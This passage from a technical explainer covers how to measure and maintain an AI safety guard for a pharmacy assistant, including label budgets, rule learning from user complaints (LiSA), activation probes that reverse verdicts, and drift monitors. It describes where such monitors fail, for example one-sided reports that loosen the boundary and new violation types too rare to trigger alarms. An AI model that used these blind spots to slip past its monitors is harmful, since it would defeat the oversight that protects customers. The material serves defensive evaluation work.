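*E* is the cheap judge's mean squared error, and *V* is the variance of the expensive judge's labels. In the example, *E* is 20/200, or 0.10, and *V* is 0.21. If the pharmacist costs 1,000 times as much as the model, the pharmacist should label 3% of the flagged messages, or about 240 of 8,000. If the pharmacist costs only 100 times as much, the share rises to about 10%. If the model were wrong on more than about 21% of messages, the team should use only the pharmacist.

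They also tested a version that sends harder examples to the expensive judge more often. In one test, the expensive judge was Gemini 1.5 Flash and the cheap judge was a smaller language model. This version needed about 40% of the budget that Gemini alone required to estimate, with a typical error of five points, how often Gemini preferred GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's. But the researchers had set the method up using comparisons between other models. The gains were smaller when they did without such data and had the expensive judge label the first 200 examples to estimate *E* and *V*. Adjusting for difficulty added little over sending a fixed share of examples to the expensive judge on the less varied datasets, and it can help less when labels are yes-or-no.

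A pharmacy that can get only 200 labels would use them all on that first step. When labels are this limited, sorting messages into piles by hand and labelling a fixed number from each is more practical.

### Test sets that give the wrong number

None of these corrections can make a set of boundary cases representative of traffic. Krause and Chang's experiment at Google had such a set, because the same loop chose both the evaluation ads and the training ads. Suppose a guard is wrong on 30% of boundary cases and 0.5% of everything else, and boundary cases make up 2% of traffic. Its error rate would be 30% on a test of boundary cases alone, but 1.1% on real traffic. Such a test can also underestimate the error rate if the guard misses a kind of violation that is absent from the test cases. Weights can't correct these biases, because they require every message to have had a known chance of selection,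 and most ads had none.

Krause and Chang also used agreement on the evaluation ads to decide when to stop training. Using a set of labels to make such a choice tends to inflate the score on that set. Suppose the pharmacy tries 20 versions of a prompt, each with a true recall of 0.80, on the same 50 violations. If the versions make independent errors, the best one will catch about 45 on average, and the team would report a recall of 0.90 for a guard whose true recall is 0.80. Similar prompts make similar errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the team should still compare versions on one set of labels and then test the winner once on another.

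### The headline numbers with every label included

Separate labels for choosing and testing change how small the well-known small datasets look:

| Study and task | Training | Choosing settings | Testing | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mozes and colleagues, offensive messages | 80 | 500 | 3,000 | 3,580 |
| Mozes and colleagues, unhealthy comments | 80 | 500 | about 4,400 | about 4,980 |
| Mozes and colleagues, neutral answers | 80 | 0 | up to 70 | up to 150 |
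| Röttger and colleagues, Spanish | 200 | 500 | 2,000 | 2,700 |
| Röttger and colleagues, Arabic | 200 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, human labels | 3,800 | 180 | 1,020 | 5,000 |
| Hakimi and colleagues, machine labels | 24,774 | 180 | 1,020 | 25,974 |
| Krause and Chang, easier task | about 400 | shared with testing | about 250 | about 650 |

Training uses 2% of the labels in the first row. Mozes and colleagues avoided the 500 extra labels only for their own set of 150 answers, where they trained for a fixed number of steps. At most 70 of those answers were left for testing, so the scores are much less certain.

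The Spanish and Arabic rows use 200 training tweets as an example. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that labelling the development and test sets also costs money and exposes annotators to harm, and they say teams should include this in their estimates.

Evaluation can make up most of the cost when training labels are cheap, as in the TikTok study. The 1,200 evaluation comments took 4,350 judgements, more than the 3,800 used for training. If judgements in the main round each took the same time, the evaluation set accounted for about $250 of the $416 that Hakimi and colleagues spent on human labels. GPT-5.2 labelled the whole training pool for $28.

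### A budget for the pharmacy

Suppose the pharmacists can make 2,000 judgements, which would take about 33 hours at one a minute. The team could divide them like this:

| Use | Judgements |
|---|---:|
| Policy: five people judge 20 hard cases | 100 |
| Training: as in the 200-label plan | 140 |
| Choosing among a few prompts and thresholds | 160 |
| Test: messages the guard flags | 300 |
| Test: allowed messages that look suspicious | 300 |
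| Test: all other allowed messages | 1,000 |

A message looks suspicious if the guard's score is close to the threshold or a larger model with the same policy would block it. The team finishes the guard first, then draws the test messages at random from each pile over two weeks of new traffic. For the invented guard, which catches 80 of 100 violations a day, the result might be:

| Pile | Messages a day | Labels | Violations found | Estimated violations a day |
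|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 278 | 300 | 86 | 80 (66 to 95) |
| Suspicious | 300 | 300 | 15 | 15 (9 to 24) |
| Other allowed | 9,422 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 (up to 28) |

The best estimate of recall is 80/95, or 0.84. This is slightly too high, because the largest pile has five violations a day and the sample contained none of them. If all three estimates are at the pessimistic end of their ranges, recall is 66/(66 + 24 + 28), or 0.56.

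The team can therefore claim that the guard catches more than half of violations, that fewer than 1% of the messages it allows break the policy, and that it blocks about 2% of acceptable messages. The last figure is accurate to within a few tenths of a percentage point because the team knows exactly how many messages the guard flags. The team can't claim a recall of 0.90, or that fewer than 0.1% of allowed messages are violations. Both claims are false for this guard, and a larger test would show that.

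Labelling mistakes in the largest pile can badly distort the estimate, because each label there stands for more than nine messages. If the pharmacists wrongly label ten of the 1,000 messages as violations, the estimated number of missed violations rises by 94 a day and recall appears to fall to 0.42. A second pharmacist should therefore check every violation found in that pile, which will take little time because there will be few of them.

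The budget is also too small to support a claim about a rare clause. To show that the guard catches at least 95% of requests to use a forged prescription, the team would need to test it on 59 such requests and have it catch them all. If these requests make up 2% of violations, finding 59 by random sampling would take about 295,000 labels. The pharmacists can write 59 in an afternoon, but a perfect score on those would show only that the guard recognises the requests pharmacists think of.

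## Correcting the boundary from reports after release

Once the pharmacy's assistant is in use, customers will complain about some of its verdicts. Each complaint provides a label for a real message without extra labelling work. But the sample is very different from the one the pharmacists labelled for the test, because it contains only mistakes that somebody noticed and reported.

Few users give explicit feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a chat tool for software developers, users rated only 0.6% of exchanges. In *UXBench* (2026), Hong, Zeng and colleagues counted 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant. In the same sessions, users repeated or rephrased a question about 15,000 times.

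Reports are also vague. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) found it hard to explain why an answer was wrong. According to *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), people who flag social media posts often don't understand the categories they have to choose from. At best, the team learns from a report which verdict was wrong and then has to work out why.

The worst problem with correcting a safety boundary from reports is that users hardly ever report the violations it lets through. The invented guard wrongly blocks 198 acceptable messages a day and lets 20 violations through. If one in 20 wrongly blocked customers complains, the team receives about ten reports a day. The 20 customers who got help with avoiding a prescription have no reason to complain. A team that adjusts the guard only in response to reports will therefore keep loosening it.

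### From reports to rules

LiSA, a method from Kim and colleagues, leaves the guard model unchanged and adds rules to its prompt. At the end of each day, a larger language model reads the cases the guard got wrong, with their corrected verdicts, and writes up to three general rules. One rule from their tests allows people in confidential jobs to share public information, such as the dates of an event.

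General rules let a few reports correct many similar errors, but the rules can be too broad. Suppose several customers complain that the guard blocked their questions about renewing a prescription. The model might write the rule "Customers may ask how to get more of a prescription medicine." That rule would also allow the forbidden example in the codeine pair.

LiSA deals with this by using a program to group similar reported cases. If a group contains both verdicts, the program writes a narrow local rule for each verdict and lists the details that differ. In one such group, people told others that a friend had attended a lecture, which was acceptable for ordinary public lectures but not for meetings of a fringe group with radical beliefs. For the codeine pair, the local rules would depend on whether the customer wants a new prescription or wants to get codeine without one.

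When a new message arrives, the system retrieves up to two general rules and up to two local ones, and instructs the guard to check whether each applies. If the system finds no usable rules, the guard decides as it would without them. Every night the system rebuilds the rules from all the reports so far and merges similar rules, because rules that simply accumulated would overlap and depend on the order in which reports arrived.

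### How much support a rule needs

A rule with one report behind it has been right every time, and so has a rule with ten. LiSA separates them by estimating how low each rule's true accuracy could plausibly be. If *s* reports support a rule and *c* contradict it, and every accuracy from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the accuracy now follows a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution (the posterior). LiSA takes the value that the accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. With no contradictions, the probability that the accuracy is below *b* is *b*^(*s* + 1). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lower bound:

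*b* = 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1))

| Supporting reports | Contradictions | Observed accuracy | Lower bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 28 | 0 | 100% | 0.90 |

LiSA uses a general rule only if its bound is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, four supporting reports fall just short and five are enough. With one contradiction, the rule needs seven. LiSA doesn't apply this check to local rules, because their purpose is to show the guard that similar cases have had conflicting outcomes. It gives the guard the counts for each local rule and leaves the guard to weigh them.

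In practice, the check is weaker than the formula implies. A new rule starts with one support for every report from that day that has the same corrected verdict, whatever the report was about. If six customers complain about six unrelated blocks, a rule based on one of those complaints starts with six supports and passes immediately. Merging two rules also adds their counts. One published rule had 170 supports. The longest simulation had only 500 cases, and the guard got most of those right without any rules, so the program probably counted some reports more than once.

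### What LiSA achieved

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use, with 50 or 60 cases a day, on three public datasets about privacy and harmful agent behaviour. After each day they tested the guard on separate cases. The table shows average macro F1 on the last day, including runs where they randomly flipped some of the reported labels.

| Method | Correct reports | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
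|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed guard | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Similar past cases in the prompt | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General rules only | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

General rules did better than stored cases when the reports were right, but their performance fell more when some reports were wrong. A wrong label on a stored case affects the guard's decisions only on similar cases, whereas a wrong general rule can affect its decisions on many kinds of cases.

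Local rules account for most of LiSA's advantage with correct reports. Removing them lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the check on general rules lowered it by only 0.003, though results then varied more between runs. The check mattered once labels were noisy. With 20% of labels flipped, LiSA scored 0.854 without the check, 0.883 when the check used observed accuracy and 0.917 when it used the Beta bound. Replacing the large model that writes the rules with a small one lowered the score with correct reports to 0.915, about as much as flipping 20% of the labels did.

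These results come from unusually good reporting. In the simulation, users reported every mistake and never complained about a correct verdict, so somebody had to know the right answer to every case. Random flips don't test for the late, correlated or systematically wrong reports that Kim and colleagues acknowledge may occur in practice.

The pharmacy's reports would be systematically wrong. Suppose ten customers who wanted to renew a prescription complain, and the model writes the overbroad rule about getting more medicine. The rule has ten supports, a bound of 0.76 and no contradictions, because customers who use it to avoid a prescription don't report their success. The bound would keep rising even if the rule were wrong half the time. LiSA lets a team set a stricter threshold for rules that allow things, but a threshold of 0.90 would only make the team wait for 28 one-sided reports instead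 of five. The team needs a source of contradictions other than its customers.

### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, train probes on a guard's internal activations to estimate, without customer reports, whether each of its verdicts agrees with the written policy of the company using it. They reason that a guard built from a language model may still represent features that its safety training taught it to ignore.

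One probe checks "allowed" verdicts and another checks "blocked" ones. A wrong "allowed" verdict means the guard missed a violation, while a wrong "blocked" verdict means it blocked an acceptable message, so the signs of a mistake are different. Separate probes matched the policy better than a shared probe in all 60 comparisons. If a probe gives a verdict less than a 50% chance of being right, the system reverses it. For example, if the guard allows "How do I get more without a new one?" and the probe gives that verdict a 30% chance of being right, the system blocks the message.

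The table shows results for three guards on two datasets. Agreement is the share of a guard's verdicts that match those the language model GPT-5 Nano gave when it applied the policy.

| Guard and dataset | Agreement, before and after | Missed violations caught | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.864, 0.926 | 0.70 | 4.9%, 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.906, 0.932 | 0.38 | 12.0%, 6.7% |
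| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.787, 0.920 | 0.81 | 1.8%, 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 0.923, 0.943 | 0.35 | 4.1%, 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 0.932, 0.945 | 0.29 | 3.8%, 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 0.898, 0.933 | 0.55 | 0.5%, 2.8% |

The probes caught between 29% and 81% of the violations that the guards had missed. These figures don't subtract real violations that a guard had blocked and a probe then released. The largest gain came with the largest rise in false positives. At the pharmacy, raising the false positive rate from 1.8% to 8.8% would block another 693 acceptable messages a day to catch at most 100 more violations.

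The probes could also learn a new rule. The policy counted an assistant's promise to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contained nothing harmful. Two of the guards had never learned this rule. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the probes raised those guards' recall on it to within 1.8 percentage points of their recall on familiar rules.

GPT-5 Nano labelled 16,422 examples from one dataset and 11,708 from the other. Sandoval and Topcu used 80% of these, about 13,100 and 9,400, to fit and calibrate the probes. The pharmacists couldn't label that many, so the pharmacy would depend on a model to apply its policy. GPT-5 Nano's labels agreed well with the datasets' human labels (a kappa of 0.84 and 0.77), but the probes also learned its mistakes. Agreement with the human labels rose in four of the six cases and fell in two, including WildGuard on WildGuardMix, which dropped from 0.987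 to 0.957.

### Noticing a change without labels

The probes estimate the chance of a correct verdict for every message, so the team can watch for changes in traffic without labelling anything. Sandoval and Topcu count how often this estimate falls below 0.5 and below 0.95, separately for allowed and blocked messages. They use a running total, called a cumulative sum, to compare these counts with those from 2,000 messages of normal traffic.

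Suppose 4% of allowed messages normally score below 0.95, and the team wants to know if the share doubles to 8%. It can keep a running total that never goes below zero. Each low-scoring message adds ln(0.08/0.04), or 0.69, and every other message subtracts ln(0.96/0.92), or 0.043. At the normal rate, the total would fall by about 13 per 1,000 messages without the floor, so it stays near zero, but at the doubled rate it rises by about 16. An alarm goes off when the total passes a limit chosen by replaying normal traffic.

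To test this, they mixed one of ten unfamiliar categories of harm into normal traffic and gradually raised its share from zero to 30%. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category reached 11.5% of traffic and roughly 420 examples of it had arrived. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on normal traffic. A simpler monitor that tracked only the guard's own scores caught all 100 changes slightly later, at 13.4%, with no false alarms.

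Neither monitor would help against forged prescriptions. Violations make up 1% of the pharmacy's traffic, so a new kind could grow tenfold and stay far below 11.5%. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking particular harms as well as overall traffic, because attacks on particular groups can increase while the language as a whole hardly changes. When they updated a toxicity classifier mainly on likely misses, likely false alarms and uncertain cases, its recall on a new dataset rose from 0.71 to 0.85, and it outperformed a version updated on random recent examples. But finding the toxic comments that a classifier misses requires labels on recent traffic, which their datasets already had.

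### What a repair costs

After an alarm, Sandoval and Topcu label 300 fresh examples to update the probes and another 300 to check the result. They accept the update if recall is no more than five points below its level before the change and the false-positive rate is no more than five points above. If the update fails, they add 300 labels and try again, up to four times.

Of 100 episodes, 79 ended in a repair within this budget, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600 and the maximum was 1,500. With all the available data, 87 succeeded. The rest would need fine-tuning of the guard itself. In the one trial of this, fine-tuning with 480 labels raised the guard's own recall by 6.3 points.

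Recall improved in 44 of the 79 episodes counted as repaired, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight, with a median gain of 1.4 points, so "repaired" overstates the change in some of them. In many cases the check mainly showed that the guard was still good enough. Even that is uncertain, because the tolerance was five points and a recall estimate from 300 labels had a standard error of three to seven points.

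Repeated changes were harder to handle. In five longer simulations, a new category arrived after each successful repair, and the monitor then treated the previous categories as normal traffic. Two of the simulations ended with a category that raised no alarm. Without an alarm, there were no labels to show whether the guard was handling that category well.

### Choosing between the two methods

| | LiSA | Regime-Conditional Verification |
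|---|---|---|
| Access | The guard's prompt | The guard's internal activations |
| Source of labels | Mistakes that users report | A judge applying the written policy |
| Labels used | All mistakes among 300 to 500 cases | About 9,400 or 13,100 to start, then usually 600 per repair |
| What changes | Rules in the prompt | Probes that can reverse a verdict |
| Likely failure | One-sided reports support a bad rule | The judge misreads the policy, or a change is too small to notice |

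A pharmacy that rents its guard through an online service usually can't read the activations, so LiSA is the remaining option. Probes that used only the guard's score caught far fewer missed violations than probes that read activations, because the guard was often confident when it missed one. A pharmacy that runs its own guard could use both methods. The probes can find violations that no customer would report, and complaints can show that the policy itself is out of date. If the law changes and nobody updates the policy, a judge that follows it will keep approving the wrong verdicts.

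### Who reports, and what nobody reports

People are more likely to report abuse of their own side. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025) asked Americans to flag any fictional comments about politics, vaccines, climate change and abortion that they would normally report. Participants flagged about half of the abusive comments, and their odds of flagging abuse were between 17% and 63% higher when it targeted their own group. The 63% comes from the abortion experiment, where participants flagged 65.4% of abuse aimed at their own side and 53.7% of abuse aimed at the other, a gap of 11.7 percentage points.

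People report harmful content less often outside an experiment. Enock and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Ofcom, the British regulator, that 20% of internet users had reported the last harmful content they saw. Ofcom figures from May 2026, published by the Lisbon Council, show that 12% of British children aged 11 to 17 used a reporting tool after seeing something harmful.

Many reports come from bystanders. At a British reporting service run by the charity SWGfL, 45% of reports in 2025 involved harm that the person reporting it had witnessed. A private conversation with a pharmacy's assistant has no bystanders, so if the assistant helps a customer get round the law, only that customer knows, and they have little reason to report help they wanted.

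That customer may even say thank you. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that users in real chatbot logs tended to praise a model for answering improper requests. Refusals were about as common before praise as before complaints, so the pharmacy can't count on hearing from wrongly blocked customers either.

Treating thanks as approval can make a system that learns from it much worse. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small models every night on the day's apparent successes. In one test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the assistant had completed their task, and 80% of the "successes" it learned from were failures they had thanked it for. Across 97 simulations of a separate shopping task, models trained on a larger share of failures tended to end up worse (rank correlation −0.81). These models were learning tasks,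 not safety rules, but the pharmacy's customers can't see the correct verdict either.

### When to stop patching

A report should start a review, and a person should decide what to change, as in the system that *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes. That system limits how many examples can come from one source, so one determined customer can't move the boundary. A separate model judges a sample of traffic without seeing the guard's verdicts, and reviewers check cases where the two agree as well as those where they differ.

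If a report concerns a case the policy already settles, the team can patch the guard with a rule or a few examples. If the pharmacists disagree about the right verdict, the policy needs another sentence. Patching may not be enough for a kind of violation the guard has never learned. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at the security company Sangfor collect at least 30 examples of a new threat before they retrain the guard on about 4,000 generated ones. In two months this process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats.

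The pharmacy should collect a fresh set when the law changes, when it starts serving a different group of customers, or when a second patch to the same clause fails on messages kept out of training. It also needs a warning that doesn't depend on complaints. In the test after training, about 5% of the allowed messages that looked suspicious were violations. If the pharmacists label 60 such messages a week, they should find about three violations. If the rate hadn't changed, they would find eight or more in about one week in 100, so a week like that is a good reason to collect a fresh set.

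The new test messages should come from current traffic, sampled as before. Old reports can go into the training set once a pharmacist has checked them against the current policy, but they don't belong in the test.
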